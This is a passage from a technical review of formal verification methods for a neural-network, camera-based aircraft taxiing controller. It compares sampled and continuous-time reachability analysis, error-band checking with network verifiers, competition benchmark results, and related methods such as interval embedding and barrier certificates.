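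| 2 Hz | 0.94° | 1.3 m | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 4.7° | 6.3 m | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 39° | 53 m | 0% |

At 10 Hz, the steering overcomes the rounding only in the outer part of the runway. This is enough to keep most starting states on the runway, but in the graph the aircraft can still wander anywhere within about 6 metres of the centre line. This is why the final set in the forward search becomes so large even though the verified share is still 76%. At 100 Hz, the steering would overcome the rounding only far beyond the edge of the runway.

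### What else differs between the runs

The sampled and continuous runs differ both in the timing of control and in how they bound the steering angle. The sampled runs use a fixed interval for each cell, which discards the dependency between state and control, while the continuous run uses linear pieces that preserve most of it. A higher verified share in the continuous run could therefore come from continuous time, the linear pieces, or both.

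Separating the two would require a run with sampled control and linear pieces. The held command would then be

φ = Kx(tₖ) + b + w,

where x(tₖ) is the state at the last update and w lies in the error band. The paper does not include such a run, or the opposite one, with continuous actuation and a fixed interval of commands.

In the missing run at 100 Hz, the verified share would still be zero as long as the analysis rounds to cells after every control period. The argument about cell sizes used the aircraft's exact motion, without any error from separate bounds, so using linear pieces would make no difference.

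At 10 Hz, rounding also matters more than losing the dependency between state and steering angle. With perfect estimates, the steering angle varies by only about 0.33 degrees across a cell. Ignoring which state receives which angle adds about 0.7 of a cell height to the range of headings in one period at 1 Hz, 0.07 at 10 Hz and 0.007 at 100 Hz. Rounding can add almost a whole cell in each period, whatever the rate.

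The dependency does matter at 1 Hz. The closest work to the missing run is by Cai and colleagues, whose composition method keeps the dependency under sampled control and made the final reachable set considerably smaller. They also tried two harder versions of the taxiing problem. In one, they trained the controller for less time, so it returned to the centre line more slowly. The baseline method could no longer prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, but composition alone could. In the other, they doubled the width and height of the cells. The baseline and composition alone both failed, and only composition with rounding half as often succeeded.

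The runs also differ in the length of the analysis step, which ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues were free to choose under continuous actuation. They do not report the length they chose, but it was probably well over 0.1 seconds. With a step of 10 milliseconds, rounding would have reduced the verified share to zero, as it did at 100 Hz. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the final set in the forward search would have extended about 6 metres to each side, which does not fit the small area they found. One second would have been a natural choice because it matches the baseline.

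If so, most of the advantage over the 10 Hz and 100 Hz runs comes from rounding less often, and the linear pieces don't explain all of the improvement from 0% to 84%.

Continuous actuation still verifies less than sampled control at 1 Hz (84% compared with 90%). The aircraft itself accounts for only about one percentage point of this gap, and the rest probably comes from the error bands. At 1 Hz, the bounds on the steering angle have to hold only for the states in one cell, because the controller reads the state once and then holds its command. A linear piece has to hold for every state the aircraft passes through during the analysis step. From 10 metres out and 10 degrees outward, the aircraft turns by about 10 degrees in the first second, so with one-second steps the abstraction region would span at least 20 rows of cells. The network's estimation errors vary more over such a region than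 within one cell, and the band has to cover all of them. The analysis also allows the error to change at any moment during the step, while at 1 Hz it is fixed until the next update.

The paper does not report a series of runs with different steps, which would be needed to find the best balance between narrow bands and infrequent rounding. Such a series would also show how much of the remaining gap to 95% comes from each error.

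### Generated images and real ones

All these results apply only to images that the generator can produce with latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. If the real camera produces an image outside this set, the controller may respond with a steering angle that the analysis did not cover.

Katz and colleagues measured how well the generator covers its training images. For each one, they used a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce. They defined the distance so that changing one pixel from white to black counts as 1. Even the worst match looked similar to the original, with a slight difference in the angle of the runway's edge line.

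However, a small distance between two images does not guarantee similar steering. In *GUARDIAN*, an attacker can make the taxiing aircraft violate its safety constraints by altering the camera images slightly, within a bound of 0.021. If this bound applies to each of 128 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the altered image is at most 0.24 from the original by the measure of Katz and colleagues. Ordinary images at this distance are probably much less dangerous, because an attacker chooses the most harmful changes, but the measure counts only pixel differences and can give both kinds of image the same distance.

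Random noise can also degrade the controller's performance. *SAVER* (2024), which describes a toolbox for probabilistic verification, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel of the reduced image. The simulated aircraft starts 5 metres from the centre line and 10 degrees off the correct heading, then taxis for 100 metres. With the noise, the probability that the controller brings the aircraft within 1 metre of the line is below 90%.

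The latent variables have no defined physical meaning, so it is unclear which conditions the range from −0.8 to 0.8 represents. It probably includes little variation in weather or daylight, which Katz and colleagues left for future work. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) treats time of day and cloud cover as explicit variables in the same taxiing task, and searches for images that cause the controller to steer the aircraft off the runway.

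A better generator would make the proof more informative. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a generator whose latent variables stand for physical quantities with known ranges, such as lighting. They compared it with the generator of Katz and colleagues on images not used to train either one. On a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, the older generator scored 0.849. A new generator with about the same number of parameters scored 0.904, and a new one with less than a quarter as many scored 0.867. Akinwande and colleagues note that they measured similarity on simulated images, and that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera.

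Another option is to leave images out of the analysis. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume only that the error in the estimated state is bounded, and analyse the same taxiing controller in continuous time. The steering rule then acts on p and θ plus an error that can take any value within the bounds. The proof holds for any camera, weather and estimation network that keep the error within those bounds, and engineers can compare the bounds with errors measured on real flights. But the bounds must cover the largest error that ever occurs, and the analysis then allows an error of that size in every state, even where the network is accurate.

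## Checking that the error band holds

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues estimated the error bands from samples, but their closed-loop guarantee holds only if the bands cover the network's error everywhere in each abstraction region. If a band is too narrow, the reachability tool can miss states that the loop reaches.

This happens in the running example with the line −0.5x − 0.35 and the ±0.05 band estimated from four samples. At x = 0.9 the network outputs −0.9, but the lower edge of the band is −0.85. With the plant x' = u and starting states between 0.9 and 1.1, the lowest computed state after 0.1 seconds is 0.817, while the true state starting from 0.9 reaches 0.814. After 0.4 seconds the computed set, [0.592, 0.792], contains the true set again, so comparing only the final sets would not reveal the mistake.

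An omission like this can remove an edge from a cell graph. The missing edge can affect verdicts for other cells too, because the forward and backward searches follow paths through the whole graph. A verdict that the aircraft stays on the runway indefinitely depends on the band of every cell the aircraft might pass through. Most paths in the taxiing problem end near the centre line, so a single false band there could undermine the verdicts for most of the runway.

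### The query and its encoding

The taxiing network has four inputs: the aircraft's position and heading, which make up x, and the two latent variables z that vary the image. To prove a band that runs from U_low to U_high, a verifier has to show that

Kx + b + U_low ≤ N(x, z) ≤ Kx + b + U_high

for every x in the abstraction region and every z with both entries between −0.8 and 0.8.

Most network verifiers read their queries in a format called VNN-LIB. As Brix and colleagues explain, a query describes a counterexample, with limits on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. If no allowed input produces an output that meets the condition, the answer is "unsat" (unsatisfiable), and the property holds. The band query did not fit the first version of the format because its limits vary with x, and the tools did not accept conditions that combine inputs with outputs.

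Bounding the network's output and the line separately would not help, because the two ranges don't include which output belongs to which state. On the region from 0.5 to 1.5 in the running example, the network's output lies between −1 and −0.5, and the line −0.5x − 0.375 lies between −1.125 and −0.625. From these ranges alone, we could conclude only that the difference is between −0.375 and 0.625, although it actually stays within ±0.125.

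ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues changed the network instead. They added a *skip connection*, which carries the inputs past the hidden layers so that they appear among the outputs, next to N(x, z). An extra linear layer then computes

D(x, z) = N(x, z) − Kx − b.

D is the exact error of the linear piece, and the query becomes U_low ≤ D(x, z) ≤ U_high, an ordinary output query with fixed limits. A counterexample is any allowed input that puts D below U_low or above U_high. In the running example, the first ReLU is always on, so D(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5x + 0.375, and the verifier has to show that this stays between −0.125 and 0.125.

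The encoding makes K and b weights of the network, so the extra layer has to change for each linear piece. The tool must also support skip connections, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues had to write custom code to run the queries in nnenum.

VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the format, makes the workaround unnecessary. It adds a formal grammar and allows linear constraints, nonlinear operations and several networks in one query, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. An analyst can write the inequality between N(x, z) and Kx + b directly and use the same network file for every piece. All the benchmarks in the competition's main track came with a 2.0 version, and the tools could read most of them. The new format makes the query easier to write but not necessarily easier to decide, because a verifier still has to bound N(x, z) and Kx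 + b together to preserve the relation between them.

### Deciding a query by branch and bound

Most of the leading verifiers use *branch and bound*. They prove as much as they can with quick bounds and divide up the rest. For the error D over a box of the four inputs, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Look for a counterexample by running the network on sampled inputs and following the gradient of D towards larger or smaller values. A single input with D outside the band refutes the query.
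2. If the search finds nothing, compute one linear function that is never below D on the box and one that is never above it, using the CROWN method described earlier. The terms in x from the network and from −Kx combine at this stage and largely cancel if the piece fits well.
3. Find the largest value of the upper function and the smallest value of the lower one. If a linear function has coefficients a₁ to a₄ and the box has half-widths r₁ to r₄, the largest value is the value at the centre plus |a₁|r₁ + … + |a₄|r₄. The smallest is the value at the centre minus the same sum.
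4. If both values lie within the band, discard the box, since the property holds throughout it. Otherwise split the box in two and treat each part in the same way.
5. Stop when no boxes are left, which proves the query, or when time runs out, which leaves it undecided.

Splitting helps because fewer ReLUs switch within a smaller box, and a ReLU that does not switch needs no approximation. In the earlier example, the network ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) equals its linear piece −x, so the true error is zero, but the bounds on the two ReLUs do not cancel. Suppose the verifier must prove a band of ±0.1 on the region from −1 to 2. It uses upper and lower lines of equal slope and halves each interval it cannot prove.

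| Splits so far | Interval still to prove | Bounds on D there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 2 | ±0.667 |
| 1 | −1 to 0.5 | ±0.333 |
| 2 | −0.25 to 0.5 | ±0.167 |
| 3 | −0.25 to 0.125 | ±0.083 |

Each split produces one half in which neither ReLU switches, and the verifier can discard that half at once. After three splits, the bounds on the last interval fit inside the band, which completes the proof.

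A verifier can also split on a ReLU instead of an input. It treats "on" and "off" as separate cases and adds the corresponding condition, here x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0, when calculating the bounds. In this example, one such split gives the exact error in both cases. PyRAT splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA's network verifier splits both at once.

Splitting inputs is practical for the taxiing network because it has only four. Halving each input once gives 16 boxes, and halving each four times gives 65,536, which a graphics processor can handle in large batches. If the inputs were the 128 pixels of the camera image, halving each once would give 2¹²⁸ boxes. Every query covers the full range of the latent variables but only a small part of the state space, so many of the splits are probably on the latent variables.

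The amount of work also depends on the margin between the true error and the edge of the band. In the example, a band of ±0.1 takes three splits and one of ±0.01 takes seven. If the band had no width, the query would still be true, but splitting the interval would never prove it.

A band taken directly from samples is close to this worst case because it is either exactly right or too narrow. If it is exactly right, the query is true with no margin. Otherwise the query is false, but the counterexamples may occupy only a tiny area around the largest error, where a search can easily miss them.

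When branch and bound stops early, the largest upper bound and the smallest lower bound over all the boxes are still valid limits on D, so an analyst can use them as the error band. In the example, stopping after two splits gives a proven band of ±0.167. As long as the tool reports its bounds and not just a verdict, a hard cell gets a wider band instead of no guarantee. Katz and colleagues computed their limits on the steering angle in much the same way.

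### The undecided cells

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues gave their queries to alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum. For roughly 13,000 of the 16,384 cells (around 80%), the tools could neither prove nor refute that the error band held. Most of the alpha-beta-CROWN runs timed out, even with the limit raised to 12 hours, and most of the nnenum runs stopped with an error.

They hypothesized that the tools perform poorly on properties that relate outputs to inputs. The narrow margins of sampled bands may contribute at least as much to the timeouts. The errors in nnenum seem more likely to come from gaps in the software than from the difficulty of the queries.

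The tools verified the bands in most of the cells they decided and refuted them in a few. This is better than expected, since random samples usually miss the largest errors of a ReLU network. The samples may have included the corners of the regions, or the bands may have had a small allowance that the paper does not mention.

In the refuted cells, the counterexamples exceeded the limits by around 5%. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore widened the bands by 10% and reran the analysis. The share of cells they could verify as safe fell only from 84% to 83% (about 160 cells), so the result is not very sensitive to small errors in the bands.

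However, the paper does not report a proof that the widened bands hold, and widening them by 10% may not be enough. Its wording suggests that the 5% refers to the whole limit, meaning the linear piece plus the band. If the piece gives 3.5 degrees and the band adds 0.5, the limit is 4 degrees and a 5% excess is 0.2 degrees, but making the band 10% wider adds only 0.05. A counterexample also shows just one error outside the band, and there may be larger ones.

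Some of the proofs that succeeded for the original bands no longer apply. A wider band enlarges the computed reachable set, which may then need a larger abstraction region. The larger region has its own linear piece, and that piece needs a new query.

The aircraft therefore stays on the runway under continuous actuation from the 83% of starting cells, provided that the widened band holds in every cell it could pass through. The tools had decided only about a fifth of the original queries, so probably few starting cells have a proof for every band they depend on.

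### The LinearizeNN benchmark

ArjomandBigdeli and Bak turned 60 of these queries into a benchmark called LinearizeNN and proposed it for the annual competition between network verifiers. In 2024, as Brix and colleagues report, alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and Marabou each solved all 60, with 59 bands proved and one refuted. Eight tools matched this result in 2026, and three solved fewer queries:

| Year | Tool | Proved | Refuted |
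|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou | 59 | 1 |
| 2024 | nnenum | 59 | 0 |
| 2026 | alpha-beta-CROWN, Bright, CORA, NeuralSAT, nnenum, NNV, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 59 | 1 |
| 2026 | SobolBox | 59 (not proofs) | 1 |
| 2026 | n2v | 53 | 1 |
| 2026 | SuperSimple | 14 | 1 |
| 2026 | Agate | 0 | 0 |

These results are evidence against the idea that the queries are hard because they relate outputs to inputs. The benchmark uses the same network and skip connection, yet the tools needed far less than 12 hours per query. The 2026 competition allowed 15 hours in total for all 60 queries, an average of 15 minutes each.

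The queries are not trivial either. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, looks for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without branching. It proved only 14 of the 59 true bands, so the other 45 needed branching or some other refinement.

SobolBox got a perfect score without proving anything. It samples the network, refines the most extreme outputs by optimisation, and returns "unsat" if the values it finds stay within the limits. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". They have the same weakness as the sampled bands that the benchmark is meant to check.

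Several verifiers agree on the 59 bands, which is reassuring because verifiers have bugs too. Across the main track in 2026, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum, though none of these were on LinearizeNN. Wehbe and Bak built another of the successful tools, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, and it came second overall. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every "unsat" answer, which would reduce the need to trust the tools.

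ArjomandBigdeli and Bak do not explain in their descriptions of the benchmark how they chose the 60 queries, and whether the results extend to the rest of the grid depends on that choice. If they picked cells at random, the results are strong evidence about the whole grid. A random sample of 60 would include at least one query that the tools could not decide about 95% of the time, even if only 5% of all queries were like that. But if they mostly picked cells that their own runs had already decided, the results are little evidence about the other 80%. Finding 59 true bands and one false one would fit that explanation, since most of the cells decided in the original runs were also verified.

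Other benchmarks in the competition show how much the choice of queries can matter. For one set of vision transformers, the proposers removed queries that simple bound propagation could prove and queries with easily found counterexamples. For a set of image classifiers, the proposer deliberately included queries on which alpha-beta-CROWN had timed out.

The 60 queries cover at most 0.4% of the cells, and no published work appears to prove that the bands hold in all the others. Such a proof may now be feasible. At 15 minutes per query, the whole grid would take about 4,100 machine-hours, close to the 3,955 hours that Cai and colleagues spent on two-step unrolling for the same aircraft. The queries are independent, so 100 machines could finish in less than two days.

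If one in 60 bands across the whole grid is false, the checks would refute about 270. The analyst would have to widen each of these, prove the new band and recompute the cell's successors. If the computed set then left the abstraction region, the analyst would need to enlarge the region and run another query before repeating the search of the cell graph.

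## Whether a continuous-time proof covers a digital controller

The method of ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues proves safety for a controller that responds at every instant. A computer holds each command until the next update, so the proof is about a different system from the one that would steer a real aircraft. They call infinite frequency "the most accurate possible model", but this describes an analogue circuit better than a computer. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that real systems run at neither a fixed nor a continuous frequency, because small timing errors make even a regular controller's frequency fluctuate, and they leave variable frequency to future work.

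A continuous-time proof can cover a digital controller if the error band is wide enough to include the error caused by the command's age. This requires little extra width for a fast controller, but for a slow one it can make the band too wide to be useful.

### A stable loop that sampling makes unstable

The loop x' = u with u = −x converges to zero under continuous actuation but diverges with a three-second control period. Each period of h seconds multiplies the state by 1 − h, so the sampled loop converges only if h is below 2. At h = 2, a state that starts at 1 swings between 1 and −1 forever. The continuous loop doesn't depend on the control period, so a proof about the continuous loop alone can't rule out the divergence.

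Limiting the command stops the growth but does not restore convergence. With the saturating controller from the earlier examples and a three-second period, a state that starts at 1 swings between 1 and −2 forever.

### Treating the held command as an error

*Periodically-Scheduled Controller Analysis Using Hybrid Systems Reachability and Continuization* (Bak and Johnson, 2016) treats the effect of sampling as a disturbance. It adds an uncertain input to a purely continuous system so that the system's behaviours include all those of the sampled one. Reachability tools handle such a system better than a long series of updates at uncertain times. *Analysis of Real-Time Control Systems using First-Order Continuization* (Gaukler, 2020) corrects some details and gives the technique a formal framework. Its version for controllers without memory assumes a differentiable controller, which a ReLU network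 is not. No published work appears to apply the technique to piecewise linear models of neural networks, so the derivation below is an adaptation.

Suppose the controller updates at least every h seconds and the state never moves faster than M. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the network, so that its outputs at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. At time t the controller holds the command N(x(tₖ)), which it computed at the last update. The state has moved by at most Mh since then, so

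|N(x(tₖ)) − N(x(t))| ≤ L |x(tₖ) − x(t)| ≤ LMh.

The linear piece and its error band already contain N(x(t)). The held command therefore satisfies

N(x(tₖ)) lies in Kx(t) + b + U ⊕ [−LMh, LMh].

This is the earlier inclusion with a wider band, and the reachability tool can use it without any other change. The argument depends only on the age of the last sample, so it covers all update patterns, including irregular ones, with gaps of up to h. The cell graph can omit the time of the last update, and an analysis step can be much longer than h.

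The result holds under these conditions:

- The original band U covers the network's error throughout the abstraction region.
- L applies at the last sampled state as well as the current one, and on the straight line between them. The last sample may predate the analysis step, so L must also hold up to a distance Mh outside the starting cell.
- M limits the speed of the sampled loop, not just that of the ideal continuous one.
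- The set computed with the wider band stays strictly inside the abstraction region.
- The controller has no memory, so its command depends only on the sampled state.

Gaukler gives an example of what goes wrong when the limit on how fast the command changes is taken from the continuous loop. The plant is x' = 3u, the controller is u = −x, and updates come once per second. Under continuous actuation, a state that starts at 1 decays to zero, and the command never changes faster than 3 per second. An error bound based on this rate would confine the state to the range from −3 to 1, but the sampled loop goes through 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on. A lemma in Bak and Johnson's paper, read literally, contains this mistake, but Gaukler attributes it to a typing error because the paper's worked examples use the right bound.

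The correct speed limit depends on which states the sampled loop can reach, and those states depend on the width of the band. An analyst can guess a set of states and then check the guess, as CORA does for its remainder. Gaukler proves that this is sound if the simplified model also covers the true dynamics in a thin buffer around the guessed set.

He also shows why the buffer is necessary. Suppose the true system is x' = 1, starting at zero, and the guess is that the state stays between −1 and 1. A simplified model could match the true system up to x = 1 and reverse the motion beyond it. The model's trajectories cannot go past 1, so the computed set stops there and appears to confirm the guess, even though the true state grows forever.

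The wider band is conservative for x' = u with u = −x. If the guess is that the state stays between −r and r, the held command has size at most r, so M = r and the band is ±hr. The model x' = −x + w, with w in that band, stays within the guess only if h is at most 1. For periods between one and two seconds, no guess works, although the sampled loop converges. Gaukler conjectures that this kind of analysis will always fail for some stable loops, especially those that behave very differently from their continuous versions.

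A good value of L can also be hard to find for a real network. One crude method multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the sizes of the products. For the saturating controller this gives 2, twice the true value. The analyst doesn't need L if the last sampled state lies in the abstraction region. The held command is then in Kx(tₖ) + b + U, and replacing x(tₖ) with x(t) changes Kx(tₖ) by at most |K|Mh, where |K| is the largest factor by which K can stretch a vector. Widening the band by |K|Mh is therefore enough, and K is already known.

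### How much wider the band becomes

With the plant x' = u, the saturating controller has L = 1, and M = 1 because its command never exceeds 1 in size. The band therefore widens by h on each side, which is 0.01 at 100 Hz, 0.1 at 10 Hz and 1 at 1 Hz.

The table shows this applied to the linear piece −0.5x − 0.375 ± 0.125 on the region from 0.5 to 1.5. The starting states lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the table gives the sets after 0.4 seconds. The direct analysis, included for comparison, follows regular updates one at a time and bounds states and commands separately, without rounding to cells.

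| Control | Added to band | Continuous analysis with wider band | Direct sampled analysis | True states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0 | 0.556 to 0.810 | – | 0.603 to 0.741 |
| 100 Hz | 0.01 | 0.552 to 0.814 | 0.527 to 0.816 | 0.602 to 0.740 |
| 10 Hz | 0.1 | 0.519 to 0.846 | 0.521 to 0.799 | 0.590 to 0.729 |
| 1 Hz | 1 | leaves the region | 0.500 to 0.740 | 0.540 to 0.700 |

The sampled loop at 1 Hz reaches 0.540, outside the set from 0.556 to 0.810 that the analysis computes without widening. If states below 0.55 were unsafe, the analysis would prove the continuous-time loop safe, but the sampled loop would still reach an unsafe state, even though the digital controller is stable at 1 Hz.

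At 100 Hz, the wider band barely enlarges the set, which is still tighter than the one from the direct analysis. At 10 Hz, the direct analysis is better, and it remains slightly better if the analyst uses |K| instead of L, which gives a set from 0.537 to 0.828. The continuous analysis would compare more favourably over longer times or with rounding to cells, since the errors of the direct analysis build up with every update.

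The wider band also limits what an analyst can prove about long-run behavior. At 100 Hz, the analysis shows that the state settles to within about 0.01 of zero. At 1 Hz, it cannot show that a state above 1 ever decreases, because an error of 1 can cancel the largest command, although the real 1 Hz loop brings every state exactly to zero, for example from 1.5 to 0.5 and then to 0. Gaukler notes that restarting the analysis with a smaller bound once the state has settled can reduce such leftover uncertainty. At 100 Hz, a state within 0.011 of zero moves no faster than 0.011, so the added band shrinks from 0.01 to 0.00011.

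If the added error, LMh or |K|Mh, is much smaller than the error band that the linear piece already needs, the continuous idealisation is a good way to verify a digital controller. If it is larger than that band, analysing the sampled loop directly will usually be better, because there are few updates over which errors can build up.

### The taxiing aircraft at 100 Hz

A rough calculation suggests that the taxiing aircraft passes this test at 100 Hz. Within the grid, its distance from the centre line changes by at most 2.5 metres per second and its heading by at most about 22 degrees per second, so with perfect estimates the steering rule's output changes by at most 12 degrees per second. The band would have to widen by about 0.12 degrees at 100 Hz, 1.2 degrees at 10 Hz and 12 degrees at 1 Hz. For comparison, the largest steering angle on the grid is about 21 degrees.

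The condition on the last sample is also easy to meet at 100 Hz. The aircraft moves less than one cell between updates, so a slightly larger abstraction region would contain that sample.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues do not report the width of their error bands, so the effect of widening them by another 0.12 degrees is uncertain. It is probably small, since widening the bands by 10% reduced the verified share by only one percentage point. If so, the continuous analysis could verify most of the grid for a real 100 Hz controller, for which their fixed-rate analysis verified nothing. It would still be necessary to prove that the error bands hold.

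Gaukler's experiments provide some evidence that the conversion helps, though his controllers are linear. He analysed two simplified controllers for a quadcopter's rotation, using an extended technique that allows a controller to have memory. Direct analysis in the tool SpaceEx gave a diverging set for one and did not finish within ten hours for the other. After the conversion, SpaceEx returned useful bounds for both. For one controller, the bounds were reasonable with a period of 3 milliseconds, but the method began to fail near 10 milliseconds. The method failed on a third controller even at 1 millisecond.

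### Irregular updates and delay

The direct method of Harapanahalli and colleagues accepts any increasing sequence of update times, but the analyst has to specify the sequence. Real timing errors are unpredictable, and they can make a system unstable. In a simulation in *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (2026), alternating timing errors make the state diverge under a controller designed without regard to them, while the state stays bounded under two controllers designed to tolerate them. The guarantees for those two controllers hold for every sequence of timing errors within a known limit. Like the wider error band, these guarantees are conservative, because physical timing errors rarely follow the worst possible sequence.

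Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, study neural controllers that update irregularly to save communication. A triggering rule updates the command when the state has drifted too far since the last update, relative to its distance from the target. For a linear plant with bounded uncertainty, they derive matrix inequalities whose solution proves that the loop converges and gives an ellipsoid of starting states from which convergence is guaranteed. They choose the rule's settings to make this ellipsoid large, and illustrate the method on an inverted pendulum.

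Their plant moves in discrete time steps, so the guarantee does not cover the motion between steps. It covers the gaps that their trigger produces, not arbitrary timing errors. A trigger could also help the continuous analysis. If it keeps the state within δ of the last sample, the error band needs to widen by only Lδ, however long the gap lasts.

Computation delay adds to the control period in the bound. If a command takes effect d seconds after the controller reads the state, the command in effect can be based on a reading up to h + d seconds old, and the band widens by LM(h + d). For the saturating controller at 100 Hz with a 50-millisecond delay, the widening is 0.06. Running the controller at 1,000 Hz would reduce it only to 0.051, so a faster network would help more than a higher update rate.

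Delay alone can make a loop unstable, even with continuous updates. For example, x'(t) = −x(t − d) stops converging once d reaches π/2, or about 1.57 seconds. However, some loops tolerate any constant delay. *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025) proves this for certain linear plants with neural controllers in which quantities that start non-negative remain so. The main condition is that the delayed command may cancel the plant's own delayed feedback but not outweigh it. The loop above fails this condition because its plant, x' = u, has no such feedback to cancel. In simulations with delays from 0.2 to 16 seconds, a network that met the paper's conditions behaved as the theorem predicts.

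### Proving the sampled loop safe directly

Direct analysis can prove safety without following the loop from update to update. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the safe commands for each state. For a car that follows another, the envelope gives the accelerations allowed at each distance and relative speed. A formal proof shows that the car never hits the one ahead if its controller chooses an acceleration from the envelope at least every T seconds. A network verifier then checks that the network's commands are always in the envelope.

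The guarantee covers irregular gaps of up to T and holds for unlimited time. The method doesn't compute a sequence of reachable sets, so error doesn't build up from step to step. Teuber and colleagues verified the car's controller or listed all its counterexamples in 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation.

They also analysed networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with an intruder in level flight. The method proved the networks safe after two of the eight possible previous advisories, in less than half an hour each. For each of the other six, it took roughly four to five and a half hours and found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples.

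The main requirement is a control envelope with its own safety proof. Teuber and colleagues could take the envelope for collision avoidance from earlier work, but for a new plant someone must first find an envelope and prove it safe. The largest network they verified had 270 ReLUs, while the taxiing aircraft's image generator alone has 1,024.

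## Other methods for continuous-time closed loops

Two older approaches, interval embedding and barrier certificates, already allowed the command to change at every instant, although ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues present their method as the first to verify neural network controllers under continuous actuation. Several other methods approximate the network in a similar way but hold the command constant between updates.

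### Interval embedding

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, enclose the states in a box and calculate how fast its sides must move. A trajectory can leave the box only through a face. The lower limit of a coordinate must therefore fall at least as fast as that coordinate does at any state on the lower face. If coordinate i runs from aᵢ to bᵢ, this gives

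- aᵢ' = the minimum of fᵢ(z, N(z)) over states z in the box with zᵢ = aᵢ;
- bᵢ' = the maximum of fᵢ(z, N(z)) over states z in the box with zᵢ = bᵢ.

For a plant with n state variables, these are 2n differential equations, the *embedding system*. Solving them once gives a box for every moment.

The exact minimum and maximum are hard to compute, so Jafarpour and colleagues bound them, using CROWN for the network and a function derived from the plant's equations for the plant. In the "global" version, the bounds on the network cover the whole box. The "hybrid" version computes CROWN's planes for the whole box but evaluates them only on the relevant face, and the "local" version runs CROWN again for each face. For ReLU networks, they prove that the local version gives the smallest box and the global version the largest. On a vehicle with four state variables, the hybrid version was almost as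 tight as the local one and about as fast as the global one.

In the running example, with the plant x' = u and starting states between 0.9 and 1.1, the global version gives the range 0.521 to 0.820 after 0.4 seconds. The hybrid and local versions give the true set, 0.603 to 0.741, because there is only one state variable, so each face in the embedding is a single point. The linear piece −0.5x − 0.375 ± 0.125 gives 0.556 to 0.810.

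With more variables, the box itself causes errors. If the state circles the origin at one radian per second, the wrapping effect makes the box grow by a factor of 2.72 per second. The taxiing aircraft has a milder version of this problem. With perfect estimates and small angles, its deviations shrink. An upright box around them still eventually grows by about 12% per second, so it cannot show that the aircraft approaches the centre line. A box with suitably slanted axes would shrink by about 9% per second.

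Harapanahalli and Coogan's tool immrax now supports both intervals and polytopes. According to Sasaki and colleagues, its interval method verified a cruise controller with six state variables in 0.12 seconds. A newer algorithm uses polytopes, which can have slanted sides, and runs CROWN with equal slopes for the upper and lower planes. This produces a linear approximation with a proven error band, so the algorithm is probably the closest to ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues' method. The algorithm took 0.04 seconds to prove that a network brings the cart with the swinging arm into its goal region.

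### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without computing reachable sets. It is a smooth function B that is at least zero on the starting states, negative on the unsafe states, and increasing along trajectories wherever it equals zero:

∇B(x) · f(x, N(x)) > 0  wherever B(x) = 0.

A trajectory that starts where B is at least zero can never reach a state where B is negative. The condition uses the network's output for the current state, so it describes continuous actuation.

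For the running example, B(x) = 1.44 − x² works. It is zero at x = 1.2 and x = −1.2, where the controller outputs −1 and 1, so B increases at a rate of 2.4 at both points. A state that starts between −1.2 and 1.2 therefore stays there forever. The proof evaluates the network only twice and has no steps over which errors could build up.

Finding B is the hard part. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018), Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues fitted candidates to simulated runs of a car that a neural network steers along a path. They then checked the conditions with a solver for nonlinear arithmetic. If no candidate passes, the loop may still be safe, because a different function might work.

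### Whether the 2024 method was the first

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues make the claim without qualification in their abstract but add "as far as the authors know" in their introduction. Taken literally, the claim is wrong. In work presented at a 2023 conference, Jafarpour and colleagues define their closed loop as x' = f(x, N(x), w), where w is a disturbance, and prove that their box contains the reachable set at every time. The related work section of ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues' 2024 paper mentions neither interval embedding nor barrier certificates.

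Jafarpour and colleagues' experiments are weaker evidence than their theorem. Their vehicle's network imitates a controller that acts every 0.25 seconds, and their algorithm advances in "actuation steps". As printed, the algorithm runs CROWN only at the start of each step and keeps using the resulting planes while the box moves, but these planes are guaranteed to hold only for states in the starting box.

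In the running example, CROWN's upper plane for states between 0.9 and 1.1 is −0.5x − 0.45. If an analyst uses this plane for 0.4 seconds, the computed upper limit is 0.737, but the loop can reach 0.741. A containment check like the one in the 2024 algorithm would catch this error. The theorem avoids it by recomputing the bounds as the box moves.

The 2024 paper has a better case for a narrower claim, because it seems to be the first to analyse continuous actuation by replacing the network with fitted linear pieces and passing them to a general reachability tool. It also applied the approach to a large image-based controller and used the cell graph to extend the analysis to unlimited time.

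### Polynomials with an error interval

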